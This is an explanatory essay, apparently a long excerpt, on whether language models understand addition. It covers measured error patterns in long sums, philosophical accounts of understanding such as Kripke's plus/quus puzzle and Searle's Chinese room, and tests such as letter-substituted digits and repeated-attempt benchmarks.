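0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a model would complete 1,000 steps correctly only about 37 per cent of the time. The same formula makes small improvements valuable. The length at which half of all attempts succeed is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 and 6,931 at 99.99.

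Independence is a strong assumption, and Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave five models, without a calculator or other tools, three repetitive tasks with a single right answer: adding two long numbers, shifting every letter in a string by one place, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Constant, independent errors did not fit the results for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for longer than such errors would predict and then fell faster. Half the sums were wrong at 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4.

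Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions influence each other. They model this with equations from the physics of magnets but leave the mechanism open. A simpler possibility is that every step gets harder as the numbers get longer, because the model has to find the matching digits in two longer strings. This would bend the curve in the same way even if no error caused another.

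Bie, Dick and colleagues provide some support for that possibility in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). They asked six models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for all six as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

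One kind of mistake is the "close carry", in which the model fails to carry from a column that totals 10 or carries from one that totals 9. The answer 902 would be an example. These mistakes look largely independent of one another. In a random sum, about one column in five totals 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum contains about 19 such columns. A model that got each one wrong 1 per cent of the time would make no such errors in about 83 per cent of those sums.

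The other kind is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted by a digit, such as 4450 + 557 instead of 445 + 557. This was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it seems to depend on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and on long sums it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) had already found that errors in older models followed the grouping of digits and had no clear relation to the number of carries. When an answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, as 1002 is, grouping from the left splits it into 100 and 2, which do not line up with 445 and 557. On sums like this, the model always got the fourth digit wrong. Hou and colleagues' steep curves and Bie and colleagues' independent carries both make sense if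 carry errors are independent but misalignment becomes more likely as the numbers get longer.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A better way to test whether errors cause further errors is to plant some. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. This required only a lookup and an addition, with no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, only 14 per cent of runs would have contained a mistake by then.

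Accuracy on individual turns also got worse as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after an error-free history, but got worse when it contained errors. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text the way it began, and a list full of wrong totals is more likely to continue with another wrong total.

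Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to the old answers. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

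### What written steps and calculators fix

A model that writes out its steps can add from the right and read each carry from its own text, so a short lookahead or an imprecise estimate should matter little. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, that would be one error in about 540 steps for Gemini and one in about 9,750 for GPT-5.

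Working in steps does not make a model exact, however. Without tools, reasoning models still failed on long numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed on half of its 344-digit sums.

Running code removes nearly all of these errors. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not drop substantially by 100 digits. It usually computed the sum with a short program, and erred only when it didn't run one or miscopied the result.

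All these measurements, including those published in 2026, come from models released in 2025 or earlier. They show that models can still lose carries and misalign digits when they reason. In newer models such errors probably begin at greater lengths, but these tests cannot show how much greater.

### Missing knowledge and faulty execution

A model can state a wrong birthday and a wrong sum with equal confidence, but the two errors need different remedies. Only an outside source can supply a birthday that never appeared in the training text. The sum 445 + 557 needs no outside information, and the same model may get it right if it writes out the columns. Sinha and colleagues call this second kind of error a failure of execution, and they argue that critics have often mistaken it for an inability to reason. Their running-total experiments support this, since models were much more accurate at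 looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks than at doing both together over many turns.

"Execution" describes some of these errors better than others. Wen and colleagues describe a model that has a complete procedure but applies it imprecisely, while Baeumel and colleagues describe one that correctly applies an incomplete procedure that has no step for a carry from two columns away. The second model has arguably not quite learned addition, only a rule that usually gives the same answers. In both cases, the practical test is whether the model gets the sum right when it has more room to work but no new information.

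Neither failure is necessarily visible in the output. A model selects an invented date or a wrong digit in the same way that it selects a correct one, and 902, a wrong answer to 445 + 557, looks like any other number. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar, but nothing about this sum is unfamiliar, so a similar safeguard would presumably not be triggered. When the carry is on the threshold, the model may give 1 and 9 almost equal probability as the first digit, but the reader sees only the digit it selects. Even with access to the activations, Wen and colleagues found no clear sign of error. Their probe for whether a digit was right or wrong was their least accurate, at 82 per cent on a set where guessing would give 50, because the activations changed gradually between secure and doubtful answers, with no sharp boundary.

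## What would it take to understand addition?

A model that looks only one column ahead gets most sums right, but it arguably follows a rule that only resembles addition. Whether a more accurate model understands addition depends on what understanding is. Philosophers have offered several accounts, and the same system can count as understanding addition under one but not under another.

### Understanding as ability

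Someone can know a true explanation without understanding it. A child may recite that "you carry the one because ten ones make a ten" and still not know what to do when the carry goes from the tens to the hundreds. On the philosopher Alison Hills's account, this child lacks control over the connection between a fact and the reason for it. Understanding why something is so takes abilities such as explaining it in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reason, and doing the same in a similar case that nobody has explained.

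Hills focuses on understanding single facts, while Catherine Elgin is more interested in understanding whole subjects. *An Anatomy of Understanding* (Elgin 2023) calls the grasp of a topic "objectual" understanding, as opposed to the "propositional" kind that a sentence can express. Elgin's book *True Enough* treats objectual understanding as a kind of know-how, which includes knowing which inferences to make and which to avoid. Elgin also argues that it cannot consist only of true beliefs, because scientific models and idealizations give people understanding even though they are strictly false. School arithmetic uses idealizations too. A child who thinks of addition as pushing two heaps of counters together has understood a good deal, even though heaps represent negative numbers poorly.

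On accounts like these, someone who understands addition should be able to do at least the following:

- Add numbers they have never added before, such as 68 and 57.
- See why the order does not matter. Two heaps make the same large heap whichever one comes first, so one can work out 3 + 998 by starting at 998.
- Recognize addition in a story. If Ana gives away 38 stamps and has 47 left, she started with 47 + 38, even though "gives away" suggests subtraction.
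- Notice an absurd answer. The sum 445 + 557 cannot be 902, because 400 and 500 already make 900, which would leave only 2 for 45 + 57.
- Explain carrying by place value. Adding 7 ones and 5 ones gives 12 ones, which is one ten and two ones, so the ten belongs in the next column. Someone who sees this can also work out that people who counted in eights would write 7 + 5 as 14.

A pocket calculator has only the first of these abilities, which fits the common view that it does not understand addition. The abilities also come in degrees, so a child who has partly developed them can have some understanding.

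Claude 3.5 Haiku is a harder case because it adds 36 and 59 by one method and describes another. This need not count against it on Hills's account, which is about understanding why 36 + 59 is 95, not knowing how one worked it out. More seriously, the adding and the explaining may be unconnected. A person with control over the reason for carrying can use it to catch a wrong sum, but a system might have both skills without being able to use either to correct the other.

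We can test for that up to a point, but any test of an ability covers a finite number of cases. A famous puzzle starts from this fact.

### Plus or quus

Saul Kripke published the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as an argument he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out as follows:

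x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, Jones should have answered 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that Jones remembers her past perfectly, but questions which function her word "plus" stood for. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that she meant something other than addition is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and that fact is surprisingly hard to identify.

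It can't be her past answers, because they all fit both functions. A longer record would not help, because however many sums she has done, we can define a new version of quus that matches addition up to the largest number in them and differs just beyond it.

Jones might reply that she learned a method as well as examples. She counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the lot. But she has counted only finitely many heaps too. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 for a heap made by joining two others if either had 57 or more marbles, and the usual result for any other heap. If she explains "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way.

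A more promising idea is to look at what Jones would say as well as what she has said. A glass is fragile if it is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Perhaps Jones means addition because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this:

- Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and quus could differ from addition only there.
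- People can be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, 28 is the correct answer, because he means a function that is like addition without the carrying.
- A disposition concerns what someone will say, whereas meaning concerns what they ought to say. If Jones means addition, she ought to answer 125 even on a day when she is too tired to get it right.

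The problem about mistakes applies directly to language models. A model that always writes its most probable token gives the same answer to the same sum every time. If the model's dispositions to answer determined which function it was computing, then 902 would be correct, because the model would be computing a peculiar function that differs from addition when the carries are awkward.

### Three replies to the sceptic

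Defenders of the dispositional theory can appeal to ideal conditions, in which Jones has enough time and memory for any sum. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. One could stipulate that she would carry out her intentions about "plus", but those intentions are what the theory was supposed to explain.

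The philosopher Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would not have to change in order to break there, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this hardly shows she has the potential to be world champion.

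To deal with mistakes, Jared Warren (2020) counts only normal situations, in which Jones is sober, rested and clear-headed, and requires the share of wrong answers to approach zero as she does more sums. The sceptic can still say that she means some function like quus and reliably gets it wrong. Excluding every such function seems to require a clause saying that she means addition.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which has an exception built in. David Lewis argued in 1983 that addition is a more natural thing to mean because adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions. It is also odd to suppose that Jones finds out what she means by looking for the simplest theory of her past behaviour.

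Developers often penalize large weights when training neural networks, which favours simple, general methods over tables and lists of exceptions. This is a good reason to expect a network to learn something closer to addition than to quus, but it doesn't explain why 5 would be a mistake if the network gave that answer.

Kripke, replying on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about Jones that would make her mean addition. Instead, other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her wrong answers look like slips in the same procedure. By this standard, 902 is a forgivable answer to 445 + 557, but 5 is not. Talking this way is useful because a shopper who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count as other people do. But a community has also done only finitely many sums, so it is unclear what makes its own rule addition.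 Critics such as Boghossian add that if nobody's words have a determinate meaning, then neither does "Jones means addition".

None of these replies is generally accepted. However, Kripke devised the puzzle for a human speaker, and it applies equally to people and machines, so it gives no reason to think that people understand addition and language models do not.

Evidence can answer the more ordinary question of whether a model follows a rule that differs from addition on sums we can test. A rule that looks one column ahead gives wrong answers on predictable sums, and Baeumel and colleagues found errors when they tested such sums. The sceptic can always propose a rule that differs from addition only on sums nobody has tested.

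### The Chinese room

A system may answer every question correctly without knowing what its answers mean. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a computer program is never enough for understanding. His main example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not say so.

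Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to work out which symbols to hand out in response to others, and he identifies the symbols by their shapes alone. If the rules are good enough, people outside can't tell his replies from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running those rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

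Searle applies the argument to arithmetic as well. A computer given "2 plus 2 equals" will print "4", but in his view it doesn't know that "4" means 4. He also denies that this is a matter of degree. He says he understands German partially, whereas an adding machine has no understanding at all.

According to the systems reply, the man in the room may not understand Chinese, but the larger system made up of the man, the rules and the stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorize everything and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still understand no Chinese.

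A defender can say the man then contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point at issue. He adds that one can also describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks stomachs understand anything.

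The memorization argument is less decisive than it looks. It shows that the man would not be aware of understanding Chinese, but defenders of the systems reply never claimed that he would be. Searle assumes that nothing inside the man could understand Chinese unless the man did, which is what they deny. This objection does not affect his more modest point that correct output does not by itself prove understanding.

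Arithmetic also suits Searle's argument less well than hamburgers do. A hamburger is a physical object, and someone could manipulate the symbol for it forever without learning what it stands for. It is harder to say what someone who had mastered every rule for "4", including the rules for ordering, counting and adding, would still be missing. Perhaps they would be unable to apply the number to things like apples. Searle considers a robot with a camera and limbs, which could presumably do that, and replies that the camera would only supply more symbols.

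Searle thinks some machines can understand, because he regards the brain as a machine. He attributes understanding to the brain's power to cause mental states, and he leaves it to science to find out what else might have that power. On his argument, therefore, a system cannot show that it understands addition just by adding.

### Looking inside the model

Language models have made the dispute less hypothetical. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no.

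Mitchell and Krakauer doubt that tests designed for people can show whether a model understands, because a model can exploit correlations that people would never notice. They suggest that human understanding depends on concepts, which are compact mental models of how things work that people use to predict, explain and imagine alternatives. Their example from science is the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's short account of planetary motion in terms of gravity. They ask whether language models form such concepts. If not, a huge system of correlations might still serve the same purposes, perhaps as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They leave the answer open, and *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that they don't define understanding either.

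There is some evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has a concept of addition, because it uses the same addition module for sums and for questions about months.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further and propose to judge understanding by the mechanism behind an answer. They start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels:

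| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A single feature responds to descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Separate concepts, to form facts | The bridge is in San Francisco |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A circuit computes sums that the model has never seen |

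Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on nothing but addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100 per cent.

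The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training to see what each part contributed. They found that the network gradually formed a general method based on rotations around circles while it still relied on memorized answers. The penalty on large weights then removed those answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a move from many separate facts to the principle that unites them.

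The example shows that a network can replace memorized sums with a rule, but it is less clear that this amounts to understanding. The network can't recognize addition in a story or explain anything, so if understanding consists of abilities like these, it does hardly better than a calculator. A calculator's circuits also apply one compact rule to every sum. One could say that the network discovered its rule while engineers built the calculator's, but then understanding would depend on a system's history as well as its mechanism.

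Beckmann and Queloz are more cautious about full-sized language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel. Some are general and others are shallow shortcuts, and the shortcuts can override better mechanisms. For example, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm that circuit, so the model is more likely to reject a valid argument if its premises sound implausible. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are distinctive in being able to override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They conclude that we can't tell which kind of mechanism a model used even when it succeeds broadly, and that a model whose understanding is mixed with so many shortcuts deserves less trust.

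### An unusual method that nearly always works

Suppose a model never carries but gets almost every sum right by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for small numbers. On an ability account, the method hardly matters. Many people would work out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, which also avoids the carry, and nobody concludes that they don't understand addition. Whether the model understands addition depends, on this account, on whether it can also do the other things on the list, such as working out which sum a word problem requires.

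Beckmann and Queloz think the method a model uses to add matters a great deal, though it need not be the one taught in schools. Two models with the same score could differ in understanding if one had a general procedure and the other had a set of separate rules that happened to cover most sums. The cause of the remaining errors would also matter, because a model that estimates every carry slightly imprecisely has a better claim to understanding the principle of addition than one that cannot handle a carry from two columns away.

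Under Kripke's communal standard, whether someone counts as adding depends on the kind of errors they make. Forgetting to carry is a familiar human mistake. But GPT-5's accuracy on long sums depends on whether the number of digits is a multiple of three. People don't make errors in that pattern, so a community might reasonably hesitate to say that GPT-5 follows the same procedure people do.

Searle holds that even a flawless adding machine understands nothing, so no experiment on how a model adds or what errors it makes could change his verdict. Experiments can still show whether a model has a grasp of addition, meaning that it can reliably apply addition correctly across new cases, forms and contexts. Hills and Elgin, unlike Searle, would count that ability as a large part of understanding.

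## Can tests tell lasting grasp from a passing appearance of it?

One correct sum is weak evidence that a model grasps addition. The sum may have appeared in the training text, or the model may be using a rule that looks only one column ahead and happens to work for those digits. The model may also have come close to producing a different answer. Stronger tests change something that shouldn't affect a system that can add, such as the symbols, the order of the numbers or the number of attempts. A model is less likely to pass these tests by accident, but its failures are harder to interpret, because changing the symbols can cause errors even in a system that can add.

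### New symbols for old digits

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, gave 12 leading models of the time sums of two whole numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. With ordinary digits, accuracy ranged from 73.8 to 99.8 per cent. They then replaced the ten digits with letters. If u stands for 0, d for 1, a for 2, e for 6 and c for 9, then 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes

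dcce + dae = adaa

The prompt gave the models the complete addition table for the letters (e + e = da, for instance), instructions for aligning columns and carrying, and two worked sums, so they did not have to figure out the code.

| Model | Right with digits | Right with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
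| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |

A system that applied the column method to any symbols should score about the same with letters as with digits. Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching familiar patterns and have not learned the rule. The results do show that these models' skill was tied to familiar digits, which fits what other researchers have found inside models. GPT-J represents 36 as a set of positions on circles, and it presumably has no such positions for "ie", the code for 36.

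It is less clear that the models lacked the rule, because the letter sums are harder as well as unfamiliar. Most are long, and a mistake in any column makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got 84 per cent of columns right and its errors were independent, it would get only 0.84¹⁵, or 7 per cent, of 15-digit sums right. Length mattered for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which got 29 or 55 per cent of the shortest letter sums right (the paper's tables disagree) and less than 1 per cent of the longest. The letters may also have made the sums harder because a model can receive several of them as a single token, which is also why some chatbots miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

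Yan and colleagues did not give the test to people. Hardly anyone could add two 15-letter strings in their head, but the models were free to write out their steps. The fair comparison is therefore with someone who has paper and the addition table. That person would be slow but would probably get far more than 7.5 per cent right.

In a harder version, the new symbols were the digits themselves, shifted so that, for example, 0 stood for 1. Qwen2.5-7B then got 1.3 per cent of the shortest sums right, compared with 55.4 per cent in the same table when the symbols were letters. Yan and colleagues take this as further proof of pattern matching, but a strong habit can also interfere with a rule that someone knows. People who know their colours are still slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue.

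Reasoning models are the main reason not to treat the collapse as a fixed limit. A 70-billion-weight Llama trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B with digits, but nearly seven times as accurate with letters. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gained little, scoring 10.8 per cent with letters against 9.3 for the ordinary version. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes a similar pattern in a different task. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was a probable one, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is as text.

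Further training can also remove an ability that a test has confirmed. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums, its accuracy on them rose from 83.0 to 97.2 per cent, but it got no letter sums right. When they fine-tuned it on letter sums instead, it reached 30.7 per cent on those and fell to zero on ordinary ones. It may have begun to answer in letters, in which case the zero would overstate the ability it lost. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and developers who train that version further need to repeat the test.

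### Order and length

Addition is commutative, so A + B always equals B + A. Yan and colleagues tested models on 50,000 pairs of numbers, in both orders, and counted the pairs on which a model was right in one order and wrong in the other. When the models always chose their most probable token, this happened on 27 per cent of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

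A model that makes many errors will often break commutativity even if it is using a sound method badly. Llama 3.1 8B got 43 per cent of the sums right. If its errors in the two orders were unrelated, it would be right on A + B and wrong on B + A in 0.43 × 0.57, or 25 per cent, of pairs. The same calculation gives 22 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 14 per cent for Qwen. The measured rates are only slightly higher, so for these models the test adds little to what their accuracy already shows.

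Many of the failures were also close calls. When the three small models always chose the most probable token, they failed in all ten attempts on an average of 8.5 per cent of pairs. At a temperature of 0.7, which allows less probable tokens, that fell to 0.1 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B's failures are harder to explain as close calls, because even at that temperature it was consistently right in one order and consistently wrong in the other on 3.5 per cent of pairs. Something about the order of the numbers must have affected the computation in a stable way, though an imprecise estimate of each carry could also have that effect if swapping the numbers shifts the estimate.

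Passing this test proves very little, because someone who always forgets to carry will give the same wrong answer to 19 + 28 as to 28 + 19.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether models ever become more accurate as the numbers get longer, which they reasoned should not happen if a model uses a single method. Many models' accuracy dropped for numbers of 4 to 6 digits, recovered for 8 to 10 and then dropped again. Yan and colleagues attribute this to different tricks for different lengths, but tokens could also explain it. GPT-5, for example, adds long numbers more accurately when the number of digits is a multiple of three, because of how it groups digits into tokens. A model could use one method throughout and still have more trouble lining up the columns at some lengths than at others.

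### Explaining a concept and using it

Teachers often test understanding by asking for a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works for people because they misunderstand things in only a few ways. Their example is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who wrongly believes that the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

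They make the argument precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, right or wrong. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f*

and no smaller set would do. In other words, no misunderstanding that people actually have can survive all the questions in S. This is how an exam with 20 questions can test a concept that has endless applications, and it gets round the quus puzzle in practice, because a few examples can identify a rule if there are only a few rival rules.

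But the inference from correct answers to understanding fails for a system that interprets a concept in a way no person would. A language model may misunderstand the haiku in such a way and still define it perfectly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

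Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
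| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the rate in the first row, so that guessing between yes and no, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

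A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that students also memorize definitions they cannot use, so a definition is not a reliable keystone even for people. It also says that the paper has no human baseline and that doubling the rates makes them look worse. The missing baseline is the most serious of these problems, because the paper's argument is about how models differ from people. Mancoridis and colleagues offer only a selection of mistakes that they judge a person who understood the concept would not make. The complaint about doubling is only partly right. The post halves all the rates, but the paper doubled only those for the yes-or-no task, so the models did get 40 per cent of the other two tasks wrong.

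Some of those errors may have little to do with the concept. In the literary task, a model had to illustrate a device such as paradox while keeping to a theme, following a rule about form and including a particular word. In game theory, it might have to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs that were all different and produced an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every one of its game-theory constructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when producing or editing examples of psychological biases, but it misjudged about 31 per cent of cases when it had to identify the same biases in Reddit posts, where a majority vote of three psychologists determined the right answer. Claude could hardly have illustrated these biases correctly every time without knowing what they were.

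The better evidence comes from a test of coherence, which needs no human judges. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31 per cent. For the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the figure was about 2 per cent, so this kind of incoherence is not built into language models. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model with a stable misconception would also give consistent answers.

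Reasoning helped less when the models had to make up their own questions, answer them and grade the answers. Across nine models, the answer or the grade was wrong in at least 31 per cent of cases, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. An answer marked wrong may still be right. In the published example, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, since they are great-grandchildren of two brothers, but then marked its answer wrong.

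Yan and colleagues tried something similar with addition, asking models to explain how to add before doing a sum. If the explanation guided the adding, accuracy should have improved. Qwen2.5-7B carried correctly in 72.1 per cent of solutions with the explanation and 74.5 per cent without it. Putting the rule and worked examples in the prompt lowered that share to between 38 and 55 per cent. The exact figures depend on how another language model judged the written working, and it seems to have been too strict. It found faulty column addition in 18 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions, although 99.8 per cent of Claude's final answers were right. Still, there is no sign that these models' explanations helped them add, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying had no visible connection to how it got 95.

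### Being right every time

A single correct answer could come from a model that is always right or from one that is right half the time. Repeating the question soon separates them, since the second model has only a 6 per cent chance of being right four times running. Small error rates take much longer to detect. To be 95 per cent confident that a model errs less than 1 per cent of the time, one needs 299 correct answers in a row. Close variants of the question are also necessary, because a model that has memorized one answer can repeat it indefinitely.

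*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, combines repetition with variation. It has 544 easy questions, grouped into 136 families of four variants each. Of these questions, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts.

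The five best of the 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8 per cent of families on average. All five reached 100 per cent when they had several attempts and needed to be right only once. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

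If errors were random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get eight answers in a row right 78 per cent of the time, and 16 in a row 61 per cent of the time. The best models passed a larger share of families than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. A single average doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally at everything or often at a few things, which matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

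Kelly and colleagues built their test from known weak spots, so the 85.8 per cent does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they looked for failures that people would find absurd. The score also depends more on sight than on arithmetic, because 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Only three families, with 12 questions between them, cover basic arithmetic. Another eight test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly by rule, which is close to what Yan and colleagues' letter sums require. Extra reasoning improved the results for text and symbols much more than for images, so a current reasoning model would probably do better on the letter sums than the models of 2025 did.

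People are not perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people questions about everyday causes and directions, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if he faces the city and then turns right. When participants were asked again about questions they had got wrong, their new answers were only moderately consistent with their old ones. Some of their errors were stable misconceptions and others were slips, much as with models. Because the study deliberately repeated questions people had failed, it does not give a human pass rate to compare with 85.8 per cent.

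### Watching a general method form

These tests all measure answers, but researchers can sometimes examine the mechanism too. The clearest example is the small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, which seemed to switch quite suddenly from memorising sums to using a general method. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums.

To follow the change, they took two measurements of each saved copy from earlier in training. For the first, they kept only the part of the output that came from the general method, with its rotations around a handful of circles, and tested how well it worked alone. For the second, they removed that part and tested how well the rest of the network could still do the sums it had been trained on, which it could do only from memory.

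| Passes through the data | New sums | General method alone | Everything else alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,400 | Wrong | Poor | Increasingly good at the training sums |
| About 1,400 to 9,400 | Still wrong | Improving | Getting worse |
| About 9,400 to 14,000 | Become right | Good | Poor |

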